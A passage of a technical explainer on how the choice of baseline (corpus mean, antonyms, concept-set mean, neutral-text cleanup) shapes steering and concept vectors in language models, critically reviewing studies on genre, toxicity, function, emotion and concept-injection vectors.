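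## Subtracting the average of a broad corpus

Mean-centring subtracts the corpus mean, so it does not need an opposite or neutral version of each example. Researchers can compute this mean once per layer and reuse it for every concept.

### The algorithm

The method that Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in December 2023 has four steps:

1. Run the model on the target texts and average the activations at one layer over all tokens.
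2. Run the model on a sample of text like its training data and average the activations at the same layer.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Multiply the result by a chosen strength and add it to the activation at the last token during generation.

To justify the subtraction, they assume that an activation consists of the behaviour, the offset and independent noise, which cancels in a large average. But if the target texts are all short stories, storytelling doesn't cancel and ends up in the direction along with the behaviour.

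Jorgensen and colleagues computed their corpus mean from a small sample of 200 entries from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They kept only entries under 500 tokens to save memory, so the mean covers short web pages with fewer than 100,000 tokens in total.

### Centring before steering

The idea comes from word vectors, which represent each word by the same vector in every context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the average vector over a whole vocabulary was far from zero. In five sets of English word vectors, its length was between a quarter and just over half of the average length of a word vector. They subtracted this average and then removed the few directions along which the resulting vectors varied most.

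The two steps together raised sentence-similarity scores by an average of 4% across 21 datasets, but word-analogy scores by only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest that analogies gained less because solving them already involves subtracting one word vector from another, which cancels part of what all words share. Subtracting antonyms also cancels any baseline common to both poles, so centring love and hate first makes no difference. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that subtracting an opposite may work partly because it implicitly centres the vector.

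Mean-centring uses only the first of Mu and Viswanath's two steps. The directions they removed in the second step largely reflected how common a word is. A mean-centred direction could still partly reflect word frequency if, for example, fantasy stories use rarer words than web pages do.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the offset's effect in three early language models. In GPT-2, randomly chosen words from different contexts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity from each score, without changing the vectors. For example, if random pairs average 0.99, two uses of a word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

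A single average may not describe all activations well. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* reports isolated clusters within the narrow range of directions that activations occupy. If the target texts fall mostly into one cluster, the direction found by subtracting the overall mean still includes that cluster's offset from the mean, even if that offset is unrelated to the concept.

### Steering stories towards a genre

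Jorgensen and colleagues first repeated the forum post's check of which tokens the GPT-2 XL vectors favoured. Before centring, the vectors for the three genres again shared their top tokens. After centring, the top token was "enchanted" for fantasy, "humankind" for science fiction and "exhilar" for sports.

The lowest-scoring tokens show what the vectors point away from. In one set of centred lists, "News", "Reply" and "National" were near the bottom for both fantasy and science fiction, as were "Advertisement" for fantasy and "Reuters" for science fiction. These words are typical of web pages, so the vectors seem to point away from web writing as well as towards a genre.

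Jorgensen and colleagues then gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story in one genre and steered the continuation towards another. They counted word stems that appeared at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the other genres'. In all three pairings they tried, steering made the new genre's words more frequent and the old genre's words less frequent.

This measure can count words that aren't specific to sport. The paper prints five continuations steered from science fiction to sports, none of which describes a sporting event. They contain swords, battles, deaths and a "surge of emotion". Stems such as "clench" or "sweat" would count as sports words if they appeared only in the sports stories, even though they suit a battle just as well. The vector probably captured the tense narration of the sports stories better than the sport. Subtracting the forum post's average over stories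 of many genres would probably have removed more of that narration.

### Loving texts against Love minus Hate

Jorgensen and colleagues also compared mean-centring with an antonym baseline. GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments under five conditions:

| Condition | Examples | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Centred loving | 500 loving texts by GPT-3.5 | Corpus mean |
| Uncentred loving | The same 500 texts | Nothing |
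| Love minus Hate | The word "Love" | The word "Hate" |
| Centred non-toxic | Non-toxic online comments | Corpus mean |
| Unsteered | None | None |

One classifier scored the continuations for positive sentiment and another for toxicity. The steering strengths were those that gave the lowest toxicity. The centred loving vector did best on both measures, ahead of the uncentred vector and Love minus Hate. The non-toxic vector lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive.

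Comparing the centred and uncentred vectors for loving text is a reasonable test of centring, since both come from the same texts. But the paper lists only one strength for loving text, 65. If both vectors used it, the uncentred one shifted the activations much further, mostly along the offset, which could explain some of its poor result.

The comparison with Love minus Hate is much less informative about baselines, because the vectors also differ in how much data they came from, with 500 texts for one and a pair of words for the other. Love minus Hate also seems to have worked badly in this model. None of the five printed continuations is affectionate, and most read like scrambled news copy, with phrases such as "the nation's greatest success". Beating this vector therefore doesn't show that a corpus mean is better than an antonym baseline.

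A fair test would start with the mean activation of the 500 loving texts and compare subtracting the corpus mean with subtracting the mean of 500 hateful texts from the same generator. Jorgensen and colleagues did not include the hateful baseline. It might have done better than the corpus mean, because subtracting it would also have removed the generator's style.

The conditions did not include a random vector either. All the prompts were toxic, so any vector that changed the subject could have lowered toxicity. The missing control matters most for the non-toxic vector, because most web text is already non-toxic and subtracting the corpus mean should remove most of what makes the comments non-toxic. If ordinary text has 95% as much of a quality as the target texts, only 5% of it stays in the direction, while differences in format and topic can stay at full strength. The printed examples of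 non-toxic comments include thanks and praise, and that friendliness may have contributed more than the absence of insults.

### Function vectors

Function vectors make centring easier to test because the model's answers are either right or wrong. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. Researchers build it by averaging the last-token activations over prompts that list several solved examples and end with an unsolved one. They then add it to the model's activations on a bare prompt such as "England:" and check whether the model answers "London". These tasks have no obvious opposite, so the corpus mean is a natural baseline for them.

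Jorgensen and colleagues found that centring at layer 15 of GPT-J-6B raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French. The other four tasks, which included forming plurals and capitalising words, improved only slightly.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J. They built each vector from 100 prompts and tested it on 1,000 inputs, five times over. They also tested conceptors, the matrices that multiply an activation instead of adding to it. To centre a conceptor, they subtracted the corpus mean from the activation, applied the matrix, and added the mean back. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, over all layers and settings:

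| Task | Vector | Centred vector | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5 | 31.2 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Capitalising | 93.2 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Country to capital | 32.0 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| English to French | 18.9 | 34.3 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Present to past | 69.7 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 91.9 |

Centring improved the vectors on every task, by an average of 14.7 percentage points. Postmus and Abreu tried additive steering at eight strengths for every layer, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the gain. This is better evidence for centring than the toxicity test.

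Conceptors gained only 1.3 points on average from centring. This smaller gain fits the offset explanation, because adding an uncentred vector also adds extra copies of the offset, as adding "Love" alone does, while a conceptor only rescales the existing activations. Even without centring, conceptors beat the centred vectors on all five tasks, so removing the offset fixes only part of what limits additive steering here.

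Centring did not help at every layer in Jorgensen and colleagues' experiments. They expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but changes in anisotropy from layer to layer did not predict the gains. This may be because they measured anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) shows that a few "rogue" coordinates can distort measures like this, and Adler and colleagues note that these coordinates contribute little to a model's behaviour. A layer could therefore look highly anisotropic because of coordinates that hardly matter for steering.

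The two studies are not fully independent, because Postmus and Abreu used the same tasks and computed the corpus mean the same way, from the same 200 web pages. Their results support the original finding for GPT-J, but don't show whether it holds for other models or corpora.

### Newer models

GPT-2 and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021. Researchers now often subtract some kind of average by default, so their results show that the resulting vectors work, but not how much the subtraction contributed.

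*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, for example, studies small models that write out long chains of reasoning and were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One behaviour it covers is backtracking, where the model abandons an approach and tries another. Backtracking has no obvious opposite, since a model that isn't backtracking could be doing many other things. The backtracking vector is therefore the average activation where the model backtracked minus the average over the whole set of reasoning chains. On 50 new problems, adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting the vector reduced it.

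This baseline is narrower than a corpus mean, and probably better for the purpose because it cancels what all the reasoning chains have in common, such as their format and first-person style. An average over web pages would have left those features in the vector. But the study compared adding the vector with subtracting it, and did not compare different baselines.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared different centres on five models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families. They found the 20 main directions among the activations for examples of one pole, such as positive reviews. They then measured how much of the positive-minus-negative difference for a new group of texts lay within those directions, as a share of the difference's squared length.

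How much of the difference the directions contained depended heavily on which centre was subtracted first. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions from positive texts contained 52% of the difference when the texts were centred on their own mean, and 78% when the centre was shared by both poles. For negative texts in OLMo 3, the share rose from 11% to 50%. Centring a set of texts on its own mean removes the shift that distinguishes the set from other texts. For political stance, however, the two centres gave almost the same results.

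This supports taking the baseline from beyond the concept's own examples. It doesn't show that a corpus mean would work as well as the shared centre, which is specific to the texts in the experiment. The measure is also geometric, and a direction can contain much of a contrast without steering the model well.

### What the corpus mean leaves in

Subtracting a corpus mean leaves in whatever distinguishes the target texts as a group from ordinary text, including their genre, format and topic. If a model wrote the texts, its style can remain too. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write both the loving texts and the stories. Three of the five loving texts they print contain the phrase "Forever grateful", and two of the printed continuations from GPT-2 Small under the loving vector use "forever" three times each. The word suits declarations of love, but GPT-3.5 also used it in its fantasy and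 science fiction stories, and it appears repeatedly in continuations steered towards fantasy and sports. The vectors appear to encode GPT-3.5's habits as well as the intended concepts, which would make the directions look more similar than the concepts are.

One remedy is to take the target texts from the corpus itself. Fantasy passages from web pages would still differ from the corpus mean by being fiction as well as fantasy, but not by being written by a chatbot. This remedy works only for concepts that people write about often enough to supply examples.

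Another remedy is to make the baseline texts resemble the target texts in form. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) builds directions for single words and names, such as "Jupiter" and "San Francisco", by subtracting the average activation over 100 varied words. Like a corpus mean, this average covers many subjects, but subtracting it also removes what isolated words have in common, which subtracting an average over web pages would not do.

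### Choosing the corpus and the tokens

Replacing one corpus mean $m$ with another, $m'$, shifts every concept direction by the same vector, $m - m'$. To see where this shift comes from, write the corpus mean as

$$m = \sum_t p_t c_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the corpus made up of token $t$ and $c_t$ is that token's average activation. A new corpus changes the shares, because a novel and a news site use different words. It also changes the average activations, because the same word appears in different contexts.

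Adler and colleagues offer some evidence about the second effect. They used statistics from one corpus to predict the average activations of 1,000 common tokens, then compared the predictions with measurements on another corpus. In GPT-2, predictions for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the measured averages, whether the statistics came from OpenWebText, another web collection, or from FineWeb itself. For books published before 1919, the similarity was 0.84 with OpenWebText's statistics and 0.90 with the books' own. Gemma-2 showed the same pattern.

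These results suggest that two collections of web pages are close to interchangeable, while old novels differ more. But Adler and colleagues centred each set of activations on its own mean before comparing them, so the scores don't measure how much the mean differs between corpora. They also gave all 1,000 tokens equal weight, which leaves out the effect of word frequency. A direct test would be to steer with the same target texts, varying only the corpus mean.

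The corpus probably doesn't need to match the training data closely for centring to help. GPT-J's training data was much broader than OpenWebText and included code and scientific papers, yet subtracting the mean activation over 200 web pages improved its function vectors considerably. Web pages may be a poor baseline for a chat model, however, because if the target activations come from the model's answers, the direction will include whatever distinguishes a chatbot's answer from a web page.

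It also matters which tokens are averaged, especially whether the first is included. Adler and colleagues handle the first position separately, and in the models they studied it receives between 40% and 65% of all attention. Its activation vector can also be much longer than the others. Suppose it is 50 times as long as a typical one. It then adds one typical activation's length to the average over a 50-token text, but only a tenth of that over a 500-token text. Subtracting the average for long texts from the average for short ones would leave nine tenths of a typical activation's length in a direction unrelated to the concept.

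This could easily happen by accident. Jorgensen and colleagues' loving texts were about four lines long, while their web pages could be almost 500 tokens long. Leaving the first token out of both averages avoids the problem.

Function vectors raise a different problem because they are computed from only the last token of each prompt. If the corpus mean is taken over every position in web pages, subtracting it doesn't remove the activation typical of a colon at the end of a list of word pairs, so every function vector contains that component regardless of its task. Subtracting the average last-token activation over prompts for many different tasks would remove it.

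## Subtracting the average of comparable concepts

An average over prompts for many tasks is one example of a concept-set mean, which researchers compute from a list of comparable concepts such as tasks, emotions or nouns. They collect examples of every concept on the list in the same format, average the activations for each concept, and subtract the average of those averages:

$$v_i = \mu_i - \bar\mu , \qquad \bar\mu = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mu_j .$$

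Subtracting the average gives a direction for every concept on the list without requiring opposites or neutral versions. It also removes whatever all the examples share, including their format and their writer's style.

### What follows from the formula

The average includes the concept itself, which shortens the concept's vector without changing its direction, as with any baseline that includes the concept's own examples. In a list of $n$ concepts, each makes up $1/n$ of the average, so leaving the concept out makes its vector longer by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. The increase is 0.6% for a list of 171 concepts and 20% for a list of six.

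The vectors also sum to zero, because the deviations from an average always do. Their dot products with any activation $h$ then sum to zero as well:

$$\sum_i h\cdot v_i = h\cdot\sum_i v_i = 0 .$$

Even a tax form will have positive dot products with some emotion vectors and negative ones with others, unless all the dot products are exactly zero. A positive score for joy is therefore not enough to show that a text is emotional.

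The zero sum also constrains the cosine similarities. If all the vectors have the same length, the average similarity between two of them is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the concepts are. This is −0.006 for 171 concepts but −0.2 for six. With a short list, some of the apparent opposition between concepts therefore comes from the subtraction.

As with a shared neutral baseline, the difference between two vectors doesn't depend on what was subtracted from both, but the individual vectors do depend on the list. Suppose a model represents only the valence of emotions, meaning how pleasant they are, and that four emotions have these invented values:

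| Emotion | Valence | Direction, all four in the list | Direction, joy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | +3 | +4 | |
| Sadness | −2 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Anger | −3 | −2 | −0.67 |
| Fear | −2 | −1 | +0.33 |

The average is −1 with joy in the list and −2.33 without it. Dropping joy makes the sadness vector point toward pleasantness, because sadness is slightly less unpleasant than the average of the three remaining emotions. Someone who studied only negative emotions could get a sadness vector that makes text more cheerful. Leaving sadness out of the average subtracted from it wouldn't help, since that would only lengthen the vector from +0.33 to +0.5.

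### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, 205,200 in total. They ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions from each result. Most of their experiments use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

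The subtraction works well here because every emotion has the same mix of topics, so the topics contribute equally to every average and cancel. The same model wrote all the stories, so its general style cancels too, whereas GPT-3.5's style remained when Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted an average over web pages. Starting at the 50th token also excludes the unusual activation at the first token. But the subtraction doesn't remove things that accompany a particular emotion. If frightened characters usually have racing hearts, the fear vector will also represent racing hearts.

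The tokens that each vector makes less likely fit this account. The vector for "sad" raises "grief", "tears" and "lonely" and lowers "excited" and "excitement". The vector for "nervous" lowers "enjoyed", "celebrating" and "proud". With a corpus mean as the baseline, the lowest tokens for story genres included "Reuters" and "Advertisement", which are typical of web pages. Here, many of the lowest tokens are typical of other emotions, which make up the baseline. This is only a rough check, because a sadness vector with a different baseline might also lower "excited".

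The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, without steering, formatting data into tables scored 1374 and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

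The signs of these effects are relative to the average emotion on the list. Adding the "hostile" vector moves the activations away from the average emotion and towards hostility. If effects are proportional to the vectors, the 171 effects must sum to zero, so some emotions would lower the scores even if every emotion raised them relative to neutral text. The experiment shows that the vectors influence choices, but it doesn't compare the concept-set mean with another baseline.

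### Removing the variation in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced how strongly the model's activations matched the vectors. They therefore added a neutral-text cleanup. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main axes along which its activations varied, keeping enough axes to account for 50% of the variance. If $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are these axes, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

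$$v' = v - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v\cdot p_k)\,p_k .$$

A small unwanted component in a concept vector can have a large effect on the scores used to read the concept. Suppose an emotion vector has a component of 0.98 along the emotion and 0.2 along formality, so formality makes up only 4% of its squared length. If the standard deviation of neutral texts is ten times as large along formality as along the emotion, and the two vary independently, formality accounts for about 80% of the variance in their scores. Removing the formality component eliminates its contribution to the scores and hardly changes the vector.

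The cleanup removes the axes along which neutral texts differ from each other, whereas subtracting a neutral baseline removes a single average. The concept-set mean is still the baseline. The cleanup can also remove something useful. For example, if some of the neutral dialogues are friendlier than others, friendliness may lie partly along one of the removed axes, and the vector for "loving" would then lose some of it.

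In Claude, the cleanup reduced some of the fluctuation in scores from token to token, but the raw vectors gave the same qualitative findings.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on a version of Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text. The original stories were not public, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones, along with 500 neutral dialogues. The axes that accounted for half the variance in the neutral dialogues accounted for only 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors.

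To compare the raw and cleaned vectors, Hollowell used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The first axis ran roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the second ran from calm to agitated ones, a dimension psychologists call arousal. The table gives the correlations between positions on these axes and human ratings of 45 of the emotions. "Embeddings" are the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

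| Vectors from | Human rating | Raw | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 of 46 | Valence | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Layer 31 of 46 | Arousal | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Embeddings | Valence | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Embeddings | Arousal | 0.28 | 0.18 |

At layer 31, the cleanup improved both correlations slightly. The confidence intervals for the cleaned vectors are wide (0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal), so neither gain is strong evidence that cleaning helps. In the embeddings, the cleanup made the correlation with arousal worse. The valence axis doesn't depend on the cleanup. It is similar in Claude, where Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81.

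### Cleaning without subtracting a mean

In June 2026, another replication appeared to find the valence axis without subtracting the concept-set mean. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and removed the main axes of variation in 40 neutral stories. Their formula doesn't subtract a mean over emotions. The highest correlations between the first axis and human ratings of valence were 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma.

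This result doesn't show that the subtraction is unnecessary, because standard principal component analysis does it anyway. Before looking for axes, the analysis subtracts the average of the vectors it is given. Write $P$ for the cleanup. Since $P$ is linear,

$$P(\mu_i - \bar\mu) = P\mu_i - P\bar\mu ,$$

so skipping the mean adds the same vector, $P\bar\mu$, to every emotion, and the analysis then removes it. The axes come out exactly the same.

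The omission would matter for steering with one of these vectors or measuring cosine similarities between them. The neutral axes describe how neutral texts vary around their average. The offset is part of that average, so removing the axes doesn't necessarily remove the offset, and a vector for joy could still consist largely of it.

The second axis depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. With stories written by Gemma, its correlation with arousal reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. With stories written by Apertus, it stayed at or below 0.21 in both. Subtracting the concept-set mean removes whatever one model's stories share, but it can't add a contrast between calm and agitated characters that the stories lack. van der Ben and colleagues also had only nine stories per emotion, so their averages are much noisier than those from 1,200 stories.

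### How the list shapes the vectors

A concept-set mean weights every word on the list equally, so a meaning shared by several near-synonyms is counted several times. Fear is counted four times in the mean over 171 emotions, for example, because the list includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified". Hollowell found that the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, an angle of about nine degrees. The mean over all 171 emotions still contains too little fear, so subtracting it doesn't cancel what these two vectors share. Isolating the difference between them would require subtracting the mean of a much narrower list, such as one containing only words for fear.

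The list may also explain why some vectors are short. A vector's length is the distance between the concept's average and the list's average. In Gemma, the shortest vectors were for "troubled", "upset", "distressed" and "bitter". The list has many words for distress, so its average is probably fairly close to general distress, and little remains after the subtraction. Steering with each vector at its natural length would push the model less towards "upset" than towards "playful", which has one of the longest vectors.

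Of the 171 emotions, 93 fall on the negative side of Gemma's valence axis. Zero on this axis is the average of the list, so the count doesn't measure how many emotions the model represents as worse than neutral. Hollowell compared the positions with human ratings for 161 of the words and found no additional shift towards the negative side, so the imbalance comes from the choice of words.

The number of emotions also matters. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random subsets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation between the second axis and arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and in two thirds of the subsets arousal no longer matched the second axis. A shorter list contains fewer of the differences that make arousal stand out. The baseline doesn't explain the drop, because the analysis subtracts each subset's own average. Partly because of this drop, Hollowell counts valence as replicated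 but not arousal.

### Where the emotion vectors peak

Hollowell also scored 25 million tokens of ordinary text with the cleaned vectors and found each vector's highest-scoring token. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), this token was a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space or a function word such as "the". The share of vectors whose top token is unrelated to their emotion may be higher, because Hollowell didn't check whether the remaining top tokens matched the right emotion.

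Some of this would happen with any vector, since the rate was 66% for random directions. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, even when the top token wasn't. Many of the numbers came from chat logs in which placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names, and the highest score fell on the digit in a phrase about someone who was overjoyed. The vectors are therefore better at finding emotional passages than at identifying the word that expresses the emotion.

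They also distinguish similar emotions poorly at these extremes. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had their highest score on the same token.

Comparing scores across emotions raised another problem. Hollowell scored 12 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one emotion, and the intended emotion never came first. Some vectors gave high scores to every scenario and others gave low ones. This can happen because the concept-set mean is subtracted when the vectors are built, but not from the text that they score. If $m$ is the average activation for ordinary text, then

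$$h\cdot v_i = (h-m)\cdot v_i + m\cdot v_i ,$$

and the last term is a constant that differs from one emotion to the next. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score over the scenarios, the intended emotion was among the 15 highest in all 12 cases. But Hollowell tried this only after the first method had failed, and treats it as a clue and not a finding.

### Six emotions in text and images

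Subtracting the mean affects each vector more when the list is shorter. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in models that process both text and images. It subtracts the mean over the six emotions, applies the neutral-text cleanup (with neutral images for the image vectors), and scales every vector to length 1.

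They subtracted the average separately for each source, such as a set of stories or a collection of face photographs, so whatever distinguishes photographs from stories cancels out. The text and image vectors for the same emotion still had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they had similar effects when added to the model's activations for a face.

In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion's image vector raised the log-probability of that emotion as the answer by 4.96 and lowered the log-probabilities of the other five by an average of 1.43. Some of this selectivity is built into the baseline. Before the cleanup and scaling, each vector is

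$$v_i = \tfrac56\,\mu_i - \tfrac16\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j ,$$

so adding it also subtracts a little of every competitor. If each emotion's average influenced only its own answer, every competitor would fall by a fifth as much as the target rose. The measured ratio is 0.29. Probabilities also have to sum to one, so a rise in one answer tends to lower the others whatever the vector contains. The large rise in the intended emotion is better evidence that the vectors work, because random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

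### Eight changes at once

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared emotion vectors in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main method takes the activation at the last token of passages for 20 emotions and a neutral category, then subtracts the mean over all 21 categories. Jeong ranked the pairs of emotions by similarity in each model. Across the instruction-tuned versions of five model families, the correlations between these rankings were 0.74 to 0.92, so these models arranged the emotions in much the same way.

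Jeong also had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write the texts themselves, and compared two versions of the procedure, one that subtracted the average for neutral stories and one that subtracted the mean over the emotions. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama, which is practically no agreement.

However, besides the baseline, the versions differed in the number of prompts, the number of samples, whether the model picked its words at random, the length of the texts, the token and layer that supplied the activation, and the use of a chat format. Jeong did not test these differences separately.

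Several of the other differences could have caused the disagreement. One version averaged over 50 stories for each emotion, while the other apparently used one prompt and one sample. A vector from one story would mostly reflect that story. The paper also gives one version's numerical precision as 8-bit in one place and 16-bit in another, so precision may have been a ninth difference.

The change of baseline might not have lowered this measure at all. If $\mu_N$ is the neutral average, the vector for an emotion measured from neutral is $w_i = v_i + s$, where $s = \bar\mu - \mu_N$ is the same for every emotion. Suppose that the $v_i$ all have length $r$ and that $s$ is at right angles to them. Then

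$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{r^2\cos(v_i,v_j) + \lVert s\rVert^2}{r^2 + \lVert s\rVert^2} .$$

Switching to the neutral baseline raises every similarity below 1 but keeps them in the same order, so the rank correlation stays at 1. For example, if $s$ is twice as long as $v_i$, a similarity of −0.5 becomes 0.7 and a similarity of 0.5 becomes 0.9. Real vectors differ in length, and $s$ probably points more towards some emotions than others, so the ranking would change somewhat. Measuring this change would require computing both sets of vectors from the same activations.

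The zero sum also undermines the way Jeong's main method chooses a layer. The method picks the layer where the average cosine similarity between the 21 vectors is lowest, on the grounds that the emotions are most separate there. But the average for 21 vectors can't go below −0.05, and because these vectors sum to zero, it equals −0.05 whenever they all have the same length. Twenty emotion vectors could form two opposite groups of ten identical vectors and still have the lowest average possible for twenty. The method may therefore select a layer where the vectors have similar lengths rather than one where the emotions are easy to tell apart.

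### Other words in the same sentence

The same kind of baseline works for single words. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it for concept injection, which tests whether a model detects a concept vector added to its activations. To build a vector for bread, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation at the last token before its answer. The baseline was the average activation at the same token when each of 100 other words replaced "bread" in the prompt.

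Only the word changes from one request to the next. If the word and the rest of the request make additive contributions to the activation, subtracting the average removes the contribution of the rest of the request along with the offset. This leaves the contribution of "bread" minus the average contribution of all the words. The activation is always recorded at the colon after "Assistant", so the subtraction also removes whatever is typical of a colon in that position.

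Subtracting the average doesn't remove the frame's interaction with the word. At that colon, the model is about to start talking about bread, so the vector may contain a plan to mention bread as well as the idea of bread. This affects how to interpret one of Lindsey's experiments, which puts a word into the model's answer and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Adding the word's vector to the earlier activations made the model more likely to accept the word as intentional. A vector that contains a plan to say the word would be likely to have that effect.

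The choice of baseline words matters here too. Most are plural nouns for physical things, such as desks, jackets and gondolas, with a few abstract ones such as justice. Lindsey also tested famous people, countries, verbs and abstract nouns. If these tests used the same baseline, a vector for Marie Curie would represent being a person as well as being Marie Curie. Claude Opus 4.1 was best at noticing and naming abstract nouns. Their contrast with the mostly concrete list could have helped but can't be the main reason, because the names of people and countries differ from the list at least as much and the model did less well on them.

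At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected concept.

Reversing one of these vectors gives, for example, the average word minus bread, which Lindsey points out has no obvious meaning. Reversing an antonym vector would give one that points towards the opposite concept. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected the reversed vectors about as often as the originals, but the words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no clear pattern. A vector therefore doesn't need a recognisable meaning for the model to detect that it was injected.

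A smaller model may not really notice an injected concept, even when it says it does. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built some vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from Lindsey's word lists and others by contrasting two sets of sentences. Injecting them early in the model made it more likely to say that it had detected a thought, but also made it more likely, by almost exactly the same amount, to answer yes to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase.

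The shift towards yes is more likely a general reaction to the disturbance than an effect of content the word vectors share, because subtracting the average over other words removes most of that content. Large random vectors similarly increased obedience in *Who is In Charge?*.

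## How the baseline affects reading a concept from a text

To read a concept from a text, researchers compute a score from the text's activation and often convert that score into a yes or no. The baseline determines the concept's direction, and therefore how texts rank against each other. It often also sets the zero point, the score above which a text counts as expressing the concept.

### Ranking and zero point

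Write the score of a text with activation $x$ as

$$s(x) = v\cdot(x-c) ,$$

where $v$ is the concept direction and $c$ is a reference activation that scores zero. (Dividing by the length of $v$, as in the earlier formula, would rescale all the scores equally.) The difference between the scores of two texts is

$$s(x_1)-s(x_2) = v\cdot(x_1-x_2) .$$

Changing $c$ shifts every score by the same amount, so it never changes which of two texts scores higher, but changing $v$ can.

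Projecting the raw activation means setting $c$ to zero. Subtracting the baseline's average from the text's activation first means setting $c = \mu_B$, so baseline texts score zero on average. A classifier built from a difference of means usually puts the cutoff halfway between the concept and baseline averages, so $c = \tfrac12(\mu_C+\mu_B)$. Unless $c$ is zero, changing the baseline therefore changes both the direction and the zero point.

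Accuracy depends on how the scores rank the examples and on the cutoff between positive and negative, while AUC depends only on the ranking. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The zero point also matters when someone compares several concepts in one text, as Hollowell did with the 12 emotional scenarios.

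### Scores in the invented example

The invented averages for love, hate and neutral text had coordinates for warmth, intensity, emotional talk and the offset. Now add two texts that belong to none of these groups: an excited message without warmth, at (0, 3, 2, 20), and a calm, affectionate note, at (2, 0, 0, 20). With $c$ set to zero, the scores are:

| Text | Love − hate | Love − neutral |
|---|---|---|
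| Love | 16 | 17 |
| Hate | −21 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Excited, no warmth | −3 | 10 |
| Calm and affectionate | 12 | 6 |
| Midpoint of the two training averages | −2.5 | 8.5 |

With the antonym baseline, the midpoint between love and hate is −2.5. Neutral text, such as a tax form, scores 0, so a classifier with its cutoff at the midpoint would label it as loving. This happens because hate is more intense than love, which puts the midpoint at an intensity of 2.5, and text with no intensity falls on the loving side.

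With the neutral baseline, the midpoint is 8.5. The classifier now labels neutral and hateful text correctly, but the excited message scores 10 and becomes a false positive. The affectionate note scores 6, so the classifier misses it.

Only the antonym classifier's mistake is easy to fix. Raising its cutoff from −2.5 to 6 leaves only the loving text and the affectionate note above it. No cutoff can fix the neutral-baseline classifier, because the excited message scores higher than the affectionate note. That mistake comes from the direction, which includes intensity and emotional talk as well as warmth.

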